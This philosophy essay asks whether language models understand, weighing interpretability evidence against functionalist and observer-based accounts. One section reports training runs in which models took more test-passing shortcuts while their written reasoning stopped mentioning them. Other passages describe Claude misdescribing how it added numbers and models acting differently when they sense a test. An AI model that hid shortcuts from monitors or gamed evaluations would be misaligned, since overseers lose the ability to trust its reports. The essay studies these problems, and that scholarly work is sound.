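Nobody could build a lookup table that holds a conversation, but one for simple arithmetic is easy to build. Suppose two programs add whole numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so that 55 plus 71 comes to 13. One program stores the answers to all 12,769 possible sums, and the other works out each answer when asked. They always give the same answers, so a tester who sees only the answers can't tell which program is which. On a mechanistic account, only the program that works out its answers could understand clock addition.

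Many functionalists would agree, because the entries in the table do not interact with one another. The mechanistic theorist adds that researchers have to look inside a system to tell whether it has the right kind of process. Alex Grzankowski defends this approach in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*. Engineers at Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Grzankowski objects that they looked only at the model's outputs, although whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces them. Grzankowski does not fully define intelligence, but recommends studying a model's weights and internal activity to discover what it represents and which algorithms it runs.

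### Features, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. On their account, a model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it connects things into facts, and principled understanding if it connects many facts through a rule that generates them. For each level of understanding, they name an internal structure that could make the connections and that researchers might look for.

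For conceptual understanding, the structure is a feature. When a layer of the network processes text, each of its units takes a numerical value called its activation. These activations define a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a direction in this space, and the further the point lies along it, the more strongly the model represents whatever the feature corresponds to. Models appear to have far more features than units, so the directions overlap and each unit takes part in many features. Researchers separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list.

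Anthropic's researchers used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to images of it. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature does more than passively correlate with the bridge. The experiment shows that the feature can drive Claude's answers, but since a value that high never occurs in ordinary use, it doesn't show how much Claude relies on the feature when someone asks about San Francisco.

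To represent a fact, a model needs connections between features. Beckmann and Queloz locate most of these connections in the layers that process one token's encoding at a time. In a simplified picture, a strongly active feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activates features for San Francisco and for 1937, the year the bridge opened, because training has set high weights between them. A model that recalls such facts might still be unable to track a changing situation. The clearest evidence that a language model can track one comes from a small model trained on the board game Othello.

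### Finding information and testing its use

In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs all over the board, so a list of past moves does not directly show who owns each square. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on such lists, and it learned to continue games with legal moves. They had left all games with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data. Othello-GPT still made legal moves in those games, which it could not have memorized.

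To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probing. They chose a layer of the model and a property, such as whether a given square was black, white or empty. They ran many games through the model, recorded the layer's activations and labelled each recording with the true state of the square. Then they trained a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations alone, and checked its predictions on new games. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It calculates

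*score = w · x + b,*

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means that the property is present.

Linear probes for black and white did badly, but more complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and with these labels linear probes read all 64 squares almost perfectly.

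Even a perfect probe shows only that someone could work out the board from the activations, not that the model does. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models. A classifier given the right background knowledge could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but no variable in the model stands for a jet stream, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. A complicated probe may also do much of the computation itself. Information in the activations can also be a by-product, just as a car's exhaust smoke shows what the engine is burning but doesn't help move the car.

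Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about their own analysis of Othello-GPT, in which they found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, so that a plot of them resembles the board. They did not test whether the model uses this arrangement. Li and colleagues had also found a fainter version of the pattern in probes trained on randomly transformed lists of moves, so some of it may come from the method.

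Causal intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe detects. While Othello-GPT was processing a game, the researchers altered its activations partway through the network so that the probe would classify one black disc as white. They changed nothing else and let the model finish. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. If it had ignored this encoding of the board, its predictions should not have changed systematically. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by erasing a disc.

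This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal record of the board to choose its moves. The model seemed to rely less on this record near the end of a game, perhaps because simple rules were good enough once few squares were left. Othello is a closed game with complete information, so success at it does not guarantee that a model can track events in the wider world.

### A network that learned to add

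The 113-hour clock comes from another experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a very small transformer on some of the possible sums and kept the rest for testing. It soon got all the training sums right and most of the others wrong, as one would expect if it had memorized the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly became almost perfect on the others too. This happened only when the training penalized large weights, a penalty that favours compact solutions.

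The researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into an angle, so that the number *a* becomes *a*/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means making one turn after the other, and since a full turn leads back to the start, totals above 112 wrap around automatically. The network finds the combined angle by using the rule

*cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B*

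and the matching rule for sines. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which in simplified form is

*score(c) = the sum, over several values of k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).*

Here *k* is how many times faster the angles turn. With *k* = 1 alone, the correct answer to 55 + 71 scores 1, but 12 and 14 score about 0.998, so a small error could make one of them score highest. With *k* = 2, 12 and 14 score a little lower, but 69 and 70, on the far side of the clock, score almost as high as 13. The network uses five values of *k*, and only the correct answer scores highly for all of them.

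Nanda and colleagues also disabled parts of the network at different stages of training. They removed the circuit, the part that carries out this calculation, to see how well the network did from memory, and removed everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. The circuit formed while the network still depended on memorized answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped as those answers faded.

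Beckmann and Queloz count this as principled understanding because one rule now connects all the facts in the addition table and generates the ones the network never saw. It also gives the mechanistic theorist a real example to go with the two imaginary programs, because the network gave the same answers to the training sums before and after the change but produced them differently.

One objection is that a pocket calculator also adds by a general rule, and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its rule during training, while engineers built the calculator's rule in. But understanding would then depend on a system's history as well as its mechanism, so an exact copy of the network wired by hand would not understand addition. It seems better to say that such a circuit is one part of understanding addition. A pupil who understands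 it can also explain why five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and adapt to a clock with a different number of hours.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers cannot take apart a large model by hand in this way. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers introduced circuit tracing. Friedman and Duede explain that this method relies on a simplified replacement for the model. The researchers train new components to give the same outputs as the model's own parts while using far fewer active features. They can then trace which features influenced one another in producing a particular answer, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

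*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, includes an example of two-step factual inference. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The researchers found that features for Texas, which the question did not mention, became active and contributed to the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model did not answer "Austin" just because the names of the two cities often occur together. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step reasoning.

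Beckmann and Queloz report that Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 by combining several partial calculations to get 95. One put the total at roughly 92, another gave the last two digits as 95, and another gave the last digit as 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

A teacher would accept that explanation from a pupil, and the method it describes works, but the model had not added that way. It probably learned to explain addition from what people have written about it, but developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict text. People are also often wrong about how they reached an answer, so the mismatch does not show that Claude fails to understand addition. A functionalist can even count the ability to give the textbook explanation in Claude's favour.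 But readers cannot conclude from the explanation that Claude used that method.

### When written reasoning leaves out a shortcut

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show how they reached their conclusions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa 2026) reports a relevant training accident at Google. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google penalized such shortcuts, and in one training run it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

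Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. By the end, the solutions showed 26 per cent more signs of shortcuts. If shortcuts themselves increased at the same rate, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

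A similar mismatch can arise without a direct penalty on the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training that discouraged models from drifting too far from their original outputs. The models learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning was about actually solving the problem.

These results are a problem for anyone who thinks that readers' responses settle whether a model reasoned well. If readers saw only the written reasoning, transcripts from the end of Google's run would impress them more than those from the beginning, because the later ones discuss fewer shortcuts. The transparency model would then imply that the language model had come to reason better, although it was taking more shortcuts and disclosing fewer of them.

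A defender of the observer-based view can fairly reply that readers who see only half the evidence are not in favourable conditions, and should see the solutions too. Google detected the unmentioned shortcuts from the solutions, without examining the network, so a careful reader could have noticed them. But the defender also has to explain why the solutions matter. The natural explanation is that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and readers need a way to check. In that case, readers are trying to find out how the model worked, and they can get it wrong.

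### Many mechanisms at once

The reference-fixing model, which combines judges with mechanisms, works only if the clear cases of understanding share a hidden nature. Beckmann and Queloz themselves give reasons to doubt this. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of many mechanisms that work in parallel, differ greatly in what they can do, and seldom interact.

A language model can use several mechanisms to recall even a simple fact. When Claude completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" make many sports more likely as the answer, while Jordan's name makes basketball more likely and the others less likely. Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board, but it also uses narrow rules about particular squares and has units that track how far the game has gone.

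Sometimes a poor mechanism overrides a good one. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the form of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, but mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it. Models are therefore less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about edible fruits, although both are valid. It is hard to say whether such a model understands the form of the argument, since it contains the right circuit but other mechanisms often determine its answer.

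Jack Merullo and colleagues looked for such differences across whole models. They separated the weights that matter for many kinds of input from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the specialized weights, the models became much worse at reciting texts and answering questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage they were given. This shows that the models use both memorization and more general methods, and that the two are partly separable. But even success on new questions cannot show whether a model applied one general principle or many shallow rules that happened to give the same answers.

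If the clear cases of understanding involve many different mechanisms, "understanding" may be like "jade". People used that word for a tough green stone, and mineralogists later discovered that it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They could have reserved the name for one of them, but the chemistry didn't require this, and both minerals are still called jade.

The reference-fixing model relies on a comparison with water. That comparison also fails because the clearest samples of understanding are people, and nobody has identified the mechanism by which a pupil understands why the Moon keeps one face towards the Earth. Beckmann and Queloz therefore look for structures in language models that fit a philosophical description of understanding as the grasp of connections, rather than comparing the models with a known human mechanism.

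Their use of the label "understanding" still rests on human judgement. They chose a description that seemed right to them and to many other philosophers, and they decided that a circuit for clock addition satisfies it. Someone who thinks of calculators will decide that it does not, and examining the network further will not resolve the disagreement. But this judgement is about which structures the word should cover. Experiments must settle whether a particular network has such a structure, and everyone's judgement about that could be wrong. The mechanistic theorist therefore depends on people's judgement in about the same way as the functionalist, who uses it to decide which abilities belong to the role.

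### What behaviour tells researchers to look for

Friedman and Duede think internal methods for finding beliefs and desires are fragile, partly because probing results depend on which concepts researchers think to try. Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked complicated until researchers probed for the current player's and the opponent's pieces instead of black and white ones. A probe that seems to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead detect whether experts widely believe it, since the two usually go together.

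Attempts to find such a representation of truth have had mixed results. Some early probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Later work found clearer patterns in larger models, and one study concluded that models use two directions, one that marks truth in general and another that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

Friedman and Duede's main concern is that different mental states can leave similar traces. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent, without believing it. Acceptance, like belief, guides what people do, covers many subjects and has to be fairly consistent. A probe that found an internal state with these characteristics could not show whether it was belief or acceptance. People distinguish the two by changing the circumstances. If the barrister would not trust the client with the office keys,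 she probably accepts his innocence without believing it.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about a study of how Claude writes rhymes. Before Claude wrote a line that was to end in "hat", a feature for the alternative "cat" was also active and influenced the wording. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model was not committed to "hat" as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves a second option open. The two features alone do not show whether the model was uncommitted or sensibly keeping an alternative in reserve.

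Their positive case draws on a 2017 article by John Krakauer and other neuroscientists, who argued that nobody could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. The article gives the example of a fish that finds its way in the dark by producing a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After they watched the fish hunt, they realized that whole-body signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that reach only a small part of the body. They applied these smaller signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

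The fish example supports using behaviour to decide what to look for inside a system, but it does not show that studying behaviour can replace looking inside, since the filtering mechanism was inside the fish. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, but do not expect them to provide the largest part of the explanation. They propose to study models as participants in conversations, and to vary the models' instructions, training, prompts, available tools and how much of the conversation they retain.

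Such experiments could distinguish many cases of belief from acceptance, but they could not distinguish the two programs on the 113-hour clock, because the program with the stored answers would be right in every test. Anyone who thinks only one of those programs understands addition must accept that behaviour is not always enough to establish understanding. Someone who thinks they understand it equally well disagrees more fundamentally with the mechanistic account, and would still disagree even if probes were completely reliable.

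### Thought logging

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a project to which both sides could contribute. Propositional interpretability means explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. Chalmers argues that finding features is not enough. If features for killing and for humans are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers who know the whole proposition still need to know what attitude the model takes towards it, because representing a war as having happened is very different from having a war as a goal.

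The long-term aim is thought logging, Chalmers's term for a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. A complete log would need to include both attitudes that are active at a given moment and standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active attitudes would show up in the activations, and the standing beliefs would be stored in the weights.

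Chalmers compares the project with Lewis's task of interpreting Karl. Lewis, unlike Davidson, let the interpreter use all the physical facts, including internal ones. A mechanistic theorist can supply evidence about features and circuits, and an interpretivist can ask which set of attitudes makes the best sense of that evidence and the behaviour. Friedman and Duede's barrister example shows why the behaviour matters, since we would often predict the wrong action from a log in which acceptance could not be distinguished from belief.

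The project avoids some disputes because Chalmers allows for generalized attitudes that do not require a mind. On his account, even a thermostat may represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. An entry in the log would therefore not show that a model has beliefs in the full sense.

A list of attitudes could also miss what is distinctive about understanding. Two pupils might both believe that the Moon turns once per orbit and that the Earth's gravity raises tides in it, but only one might see that the tides explain the rotation. To capture this difference, the log would have to record how one belief leads to another and what the pupil could work out from them. Researchers would need both interventions and new questions to check that record.

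## Can the ideal observers be specified?

On an observer-based account, people decide both what the word "understanding" covers and which systems have it, whereas functionalists and mechanistic theorists need people only for the first. Defenders of an observer-based account must name the judges, describe the conditions in which their verdicts count, and show that the verdicts settle the facts instead of just reporting them. Wright developed a strict test for such accounts largely with colour in mind, but we can also apply it to "this model understands".

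### Wright's four conditions

Wright first had to repair the schema. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why, using the example of a red chameleon that sits on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its colour properly, an observer has to turn on the light, and the chameleon then turns green to match the carpet. In good conditions the observer would judge it to be green, so the simple schema implies that it is green in the dark, when it is actually red. Wright avoids this by putting the conditions first:

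*If conditions C hold, then x is F if and only if observer O judges that x is F.*

Wright calls this a provisional equation. It has no implications for the chameleon in the dark, and it gives the right answer once the light is on. In our case, x is a language model and F is understanding why the Moon keeps one face towards the Earth. The equation means only that the fact and the judgement match, which could be because the judge is good at detecting the fact. Wright holds that the judgement determines the fact only if the equation meets four conditions, and he thinks the equation for colour meets all four.

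Anyone who has the concept must be able to know a priori that the equation is true. One side of the equation states a fact about x and the other a fact about an observer. As the lecture notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, & self-knowledge* point out, we need to explain how anyone could know without investigation that the two match. If the concept itself connects them, the observer's judgement is part of what the concept is about. The concept of a square fails this condition, because only experience shows how reliably people recognize squares by eye, and when a measurement conflicts with what people see, we trust the measurement.

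Understanding is like squareness in that attentive judges can be wrong about it. Suppose that attentive adults talk with a model for ten hours and judge that it understands the Moon's rotation. If the model then gets nine out of ten new questions about other moons wrong, most people would conclude that the adults were mistaken. A defender of response-dependence could require the judges to ask those questions before giving a verdict. But there are always further questions, and the more of them the conditions include, the closer judging comes to simply scoring the answers.

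The conditions must also be substantial, so they can't be defined as whatever it takes to be right. Wright meets this requirement for colour by choosing statistically normal conditions, such as ordinary daylight. But people normally judge a chatbot after exchanging some casual messages, and few people would trust a verdict reached that way. A defender of response-dependence therefore has to specify better conditions than the normal ones and explain what makes them better. One could require practised, unprejudiced judges, as Hume did for art critics, but it is difficult to say which opinions about machines are prejudices without first deciding whether machines understand.

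The philosopher Paul Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), gives a general reason to expect this difficulty. Almost anything can lead a person to almost any belief, given suitable background beliefs. In his example, Neil sees a currawong and takes it for a magpie. Neil may do so because he believes that magpies look like that, that no other birds live nearby, or that the Pope is always right and has called this bird a magpie. To guarantee that Neil makes no mistake, we would have to exclude every set of beliefs that could mislead him, and there are endlessly many such sets.

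Boghossian criticises theories that must describe ideal conditions without mentioning beliefs, which Wright does not attempt. But the endless list of beliefs to exclude is also a problem for specifying ideal judges of language models. One judge may think that a model understands because an advertisement said so, and another may deny it because a trusted teacher said that no machine could. We can exclude these two by describing them, but to exclude everyone like them we would have to say "people with misleading beliefs", which is a "whatever-it-takes" specification. Colour judgements are less vulnerable, since a ripe tomato still looks red to someone who believes that a trusted authority has declared it green.

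Under Wright's independence condition, the specification can't assume any of the facts in question. This condition is hard to meet for shape as well. An observer has to look at an object from several sides, so the specification must assume that the object's shape stays the same in the meantime, and therefore that it already has one. Wright suggests that several observers could look at once from different positions. Judging understanding also takes time, and a human pupil may learn something during a long examination. A language model is easier to examine with many judges at once, because engineers can keep its weights fixed and run a thousand copies, so that each judge puts one question to a fresh copy. This doesn't assume that the model understands anything, although the specification must still make assumptions about the judges.

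Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the judgements match the facts. Wright's example is pain. Someone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and this equation seems to meet all the other conditions. But the match is better explained by people's direct awareness of their own pains, and judging that one is in pain does not produce the pain. The match between good examiners' judgements and understanding also has an obvious explanation. Examiners ask questions that a pupil is unlikely to answer well without understanding the topic, so understanding is something they discover. Borderline cases are more promising for the defender. If a pupil can do everything except explain the topic to a child, the examiners may know all her abilities and still have to decide whether to say she understands.

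On Wright's test, then, "understands" is closer to "square" than to "red", except perhaps at the borderline.

### Judges who must already understand

We can explain redness in terms of sensations of red without circularity, because those sensations are not themselves red. Wheeler points out that the transparency model can't avoid circularity this way for intelligence, because it explains being intelligent as being judged intelligent, and judging requires intelligence. The same problem arises for understanding, since nobody can judge that a model understands the Moon's rotation without understanding what the judgement means. Wheeler claims only that this circularity threatens the transparency model, and does not consider how its defenders might respond.

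Defenders of response-dependent accounts usually respond to the charge of circularity by saying that the account is not meant to be reductive, so the concept can harmlessly appear on both sides of the schema. This seems right for colour, since the observer of a red thing does not have to be red. But a judge of understanding has to understand something, and a general account of understanding is supposed to cover that fact too.

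Boghossian develops this into a stronger objection about the content of thoughts, meaning what they are about. If the best judgements determine the content of every thought, they must already have content themselves, or they would not be judgements about anything. The account therefore assumes the kind of fact it says judgements determine, which breaks the independence condition. Boghossian thinks judgement-dependence clearly suits what is chic or fashionable, less clearly suits colour, and is impossible for content.

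Suppose that people understand things only because other people judge that they do. This account is consistent with a community in which everyone understands and judges that the others do. It is equally consistent with the same people understanding nothing, because they then couldn't make judgements, and so nobody would judge that anyone understands. The account doesn't determine which description is true, so something other than judgement has to settle whether at least some of the judges understand.

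Byrne avoids the circle by treating neither side of the schema as more basic than the other. This is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that responses determine the facts, which is what makes an observer-based account a rival to functionalism.

One could also restrict the account to machines, so that machine understanding consists in the verdicts of human judges and human understanding consists in something else. The account would not be circular, because the judges are not machines. Searle held a similar view of the intentionality that computers seem to have. But on this account, "understands" would mean different things for a pupil and a model. A teacher who says that a model understands the Moon better than her pupils do would be comparing two different properties, although she presumably means to compare the model and the pupils in the same respect.

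### Byrne's dilemma

In *Folk psychological models and the metaphysics of belief* (2023), Krzysztof Poslajko presents the choice of interpreter as a dilemma. If the interpreter is ideal, her method is so unlike ordinary interpretation that the theory becomes useless. If she is an ordinary person, whatever she attributes is true by definition, although everyone knows that ordinary people make mistakes about each other's beliefs. Poslajko endorses this argument and credits it to Byrne, whose article argues mainly by counterexample.

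The dilemma applies to language models. An imaginary judge who never tires and can ask a million questions has little in common with a teacher reading a transcript, so it is unclear why the judge's verdict should determine whether the teacher is right. But if the teacher's own verdict settles the matter, she can't be wrong about whether the model understands, even when it has recited a paragraph from its training data.

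The argument overlooks a judge between the two extremes, an ordinary person in good conditions. A defender could try to specify good conditions for judging understanding, as one would for colour, which an ordinary observer can get wrong under orange street lamps. But Wright's conditions show that such a judge of understanding is hard to describe. Without mentioning reliability, the description must exclude enough misleading circumstances to make the judge reliable.

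Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, accepts that both options are bad and argues that interpretivists need neither. In his example, George pretends to be a vegetarian on moral grounds to impress his new boss, Nadia. He denounces factory farming and refuses meat whenever she is there, so she concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Her idea of that belief is right, and includes avoiding burgers when nobody is watching, but she is wrong to think that George fits it. Curry therefore makes beliefs depend on the interpreter's model of a believer, which is her picture of what someone with the belief is like. Having the belief means fitting that model well enough, whether or not she judges correctly who fits it.

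A teacher likewise has a picture of a pupil who understands the Moon's rotation, and it probably includes answering questions the pupil has never seen. A chatbot can convince her that it understands without fitting that picture. Poslajko grants that Curry's account allows interpreters to be wrong, but he thinks Curry no longer explains how interpretation *constitutes* beliefs. Even if the truth of a claim is relative to people's perspectives, the facts need not depend on those people. For example, some philosophers hold that the truth of claims about the future is relative to the context in which someone assesses them, but they don't think that assessing such claims brings the future about. Poslajko asks whether beliefs could exist without interpreters, and whether we could know the answer a priori. He prefers plain dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to have a suitable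 pattern of dispositions.

Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, argues that beliefs could not exist without interpreters because, unless we appeal to hidden inner states, only interpreters' models of believers can determine which dispositions are suitable for having a given belief. He compares beliefs to money. Metal discs, pieces of paper and entries in digital ledgers have little in common physically, but the way people treat them makes them all the same currency.

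An obvious objection is that our ancestors must have had beliefs before they could interpret one another. Curry replies that when we imagine those ancestors as believers, we are applying our own models to them. But the dispositions we imagine would have existed anyway, so Curry's interpreters still resemble the astronomers who defined "planet" more than they resemble observers of colour. For a tester, the result is close to functionalism with a separate list of required abilities for each teacher. Two teachers could disagree about a chatbot because their lists differ, but neither could make it meet her list by judging that it did.

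Mölder (2018), in *Mind Re-ascribed*, proposes instead that people have the mental states that someone could *canonically* ascribe to them. Jackman (2017), in *Interpretivism and “Canonical” Ascriptions*, quotes the definition. A canonical ascription comes close to the best possible fit with the evidence, and it would not need revision if someone made it. The evidence consists of the subject's other mental states, behaviour, surroundings and personal background. Ordinary people can in principle make such ascriptions, but many of their actual ascriptions fall short of this standard, so they can be wrong.

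Mölder rejects the ideal interpreter because he thinks that ordinary ascriptions could match hers only by luck. Jackman objects that an ordinary ascription can be true because it matches what the ideal interpreter would say, even if the person who made it had much less evidence. He compares this with the view, often credited to Charles Peirce, that the truth is what investigators would believe at the end of inquiry, which nobody takes to imply that all present beliefs are false. Jackman still prefers Mölder's standard, but for a different reason. If no set of rules captures what it is to be rational, there may be no single interpretation that fits the evidence best, and then an ideal interpreter would have no definite answer to give.

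Mölder's standard deals with the dilemma about as well as Curry's and gives the judge a smaller role. Whether an ascription needs revision depends on the evidence, and a person cannot make it canonical by refusing to revise it. Jackman observes that without the restriction to those four kinds of evidence, the definition would be compatible with theories that tie beliefs to brain states. The view counts as interpretivism partly because it excludes evidence such as brain scans. For a language model, the corresponding restriction would exclude probes and causal interventions, and a defender of the view would have to justify excluding them.

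### Subjects who defeat their interpreters

Byrne's counterexamples show how an ideal interpreter could miss what someone believes. In the first, a believer gives off rays that confuse every interpreter nearby. Asking what an interpreter would say if the believer stopped giving off rays may not help, because his beliefs might cause the rays, in which case he would have different beliefs without them. Wright's provisional equation doesn't help either, because any interpreter who came near would still get his beliefs wrong.

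Language models are trained to produce replies that people like, so a model could write so agreeably that every judge overestimates its understanding. One remedy is to rewrite its answers in flat prose before the judges see them. This could work for short factual answers. But explaining a topic clearly is part of understanding it, so an editor who removed everything persuasive might also remove evidence the judges need.

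The next believer has extraordinary powers of perception and believes, correctly and on excellent evidence, that nobody is watching him. If an interpreter tried to observe him, however subtly, he would notice and stop believing it, so no interpreter can discover this belief. The provisional equation avoids a false result here, as it did with the chameleon, because it applies only while someone is interpreting him. But as Byrne notes, the account then no longer covers the beliefs of anyone who is not being interpreted.

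That limitation is serious for language models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Suppose a model reasons carefully when a conversation looks like an examination and guesses when it looks like a chat with a student. With a provisional equation whose conditions describe an examination, we could conclude that the model understands the Moon's rotation during examinations, but not whether it understands it during chats, which is what the student wants to know.

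The two cases differ in ways that help the tester. Byrne's believer notices every observer, whereas a model cannot detect someone who reads the record of an ordinary conversation a week later. Judges can use such records, but then they can't choose the questions. They can also disguise a test as a chat, but they need a way to check that the disguise worked, and the model may recognize the test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Byrne's believer also loses his belief when he notices the observer, while a model that works harder in examinations has the same weights throughout, so a functionalist can say that the model has the ability but does not always use it. A defender of the transparency model has to decide which conversations show the model in good light, as with GPT-4.5 and its persona prompt.

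In Byrne's remaining case, an ordinary one, you are walking alone in a forest and glimpse a rabbit in the long grass. You have seen many rabbits, so you show no sign of noticing it, and you forget it before you get home. You did believe there was a rabbit ahead, and if you had met a hunter just afterwards and wanted to help, you would have mentioned it. But an interpreter who knew only what you actually did could not tell that you had seen it. She would have to know what you would have done in many other situations, and no ordinary interpreter knows that much.

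With a language model, she could find out a good deal of it. Engineers can return to any point in a recorded conversation, put a different question and see how the model responds, so the interpreter could send in the hunter after all. She still could not ask every possible question, but she could test so many of the alternatives that the problem Byrne considers fatal for human subjects is less serious for models. An interpreter who relies on thousands of these experiments is doing much the same thing as a functionalist's tester.

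Byrne concedes that his looser version of Turing's criterion, on which convincing a suitable judge is enough for having a mind, may be very hard to refute. Even if it is true, it does not settle the dispute between the two teachers, because they could both accept that the chatbot has a mind and still disagree about whether it understands the Moon.

### How much the observers may know

Defenders must also decide whether to tell the judges how the model works, and both options have problems. If the judges see only behaviour, a lookup-table machine will convince them that it understands, and on the transparency model it therefore does. If they learn that the machine stored every reply in advance, most of them will presumably change their minds. But they will do so because of a fact about the machine, and we could state that fact without mentioning the judges, just as Byrne's theory about the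 string "snow is white" doesn't really need an interpreter.

Mölder's view suggests that the ideal observers should not be told how the model works internally. He adopts Dennett's comparison of mental states with dust. Scientists could not discover that dust is really something else, because dust has no hidden nature, and Mölder thinks the same is true of beliefs. He finds it unintelligible that someone could meet all the ordinary conditions for a desire and yet lack it because a hidden property is missing. He allows that neuroscience may gradually change what people mean by mental words, but he does not regard that as a discovery about the mind.

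If the same goes for understanding, a lookup table that met every ordinary condition would understand. But ordinary practice takes account of where answers come from. Examiners who find an earpiece in a pupil's ear withdraw their judgment that she understands, however good her answers were, and nobody objects that they are no longer judging understanding. Anyone who wants the judges to ignore how answers are produced has to explain why an earpiece is relevant and a table of stored replies is not.

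Informing the judges is difficult. Byrne remarks that nobody could tell whether a painting is beautiful from a description of the colour patches on the canvas. Similarly, an ordinary judge given a list of a model's billions of weights would learn nothing about whether the model understands. Someone has to summarize the mechanism, for example by saying that the model uses the same stored information in many different answers. Whoever writes the summary must decide which facts matter, and that choice may determine the verdict in advance.

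The summary must also leave out facts about minds. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a brainless human body controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer is a kind of lookup table, containing a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do in each situation. Peacocke says that the body has no beliefs. People who agree may be thinking of the Martians as the ones in control, but the judges can't take the Martians into account without first knowing whether they have minds, and Venusians might be controlling them. Byrne avoids this problem by shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull. He thinks this should make no difference to our considered opinion, and he is not sure that Peacocke is right about the body. Judges of a chatbot should likewise hear how it produces its replies, but not that clever programmers wrote those replies, since the judges might then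 credit the programmers instead.

Even well-informed judges may judge badly because, as Turing noticed, learning how a machine works can spoil the impression of intelligence. Judges who reacted this way to every mechanism would be no help, since they would presumably also stop attributing understanding to a pupil once they learned enough about how the pupil's brain works. The defender needs judges who accept some mechanisms as compatible with understanding and reject others, and must explain why they do so.

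### Different mechanisms with the same verdict

The best reply for the observers is that the mechanisms they accept may have nothing in common except that they accept them. Curry's analogy with colour relies on the fact that surfaces with different reflectances can look exactly alike. The surface affects what people see, but the surfaces count as the same colour because people respond to them in the same way. Similarly, informed judges might accept a human brain, a transformer and some future machine but reject the lookup table, even though no property of the mechanisms themselves separates the accepted ones from the rejected one. The judges would then be needed to settle which mechanisms understand, even though they knew how each one worked.

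This has some support. Curry contrasts beliefs with fructose. Chemists use "fructose" to refer to a sugar whose nature does not depend on them, whereas he sees no guarantee that the dispositions people group together as a belief have any underlying unity. Mölder also thinks several kinds of neural state may correspond to what people regard as a single mental state. If language models are a "motley mix" of mechanisms, as Beckmann and Queloz say, even the mechanisms inside one model may not have much in common.

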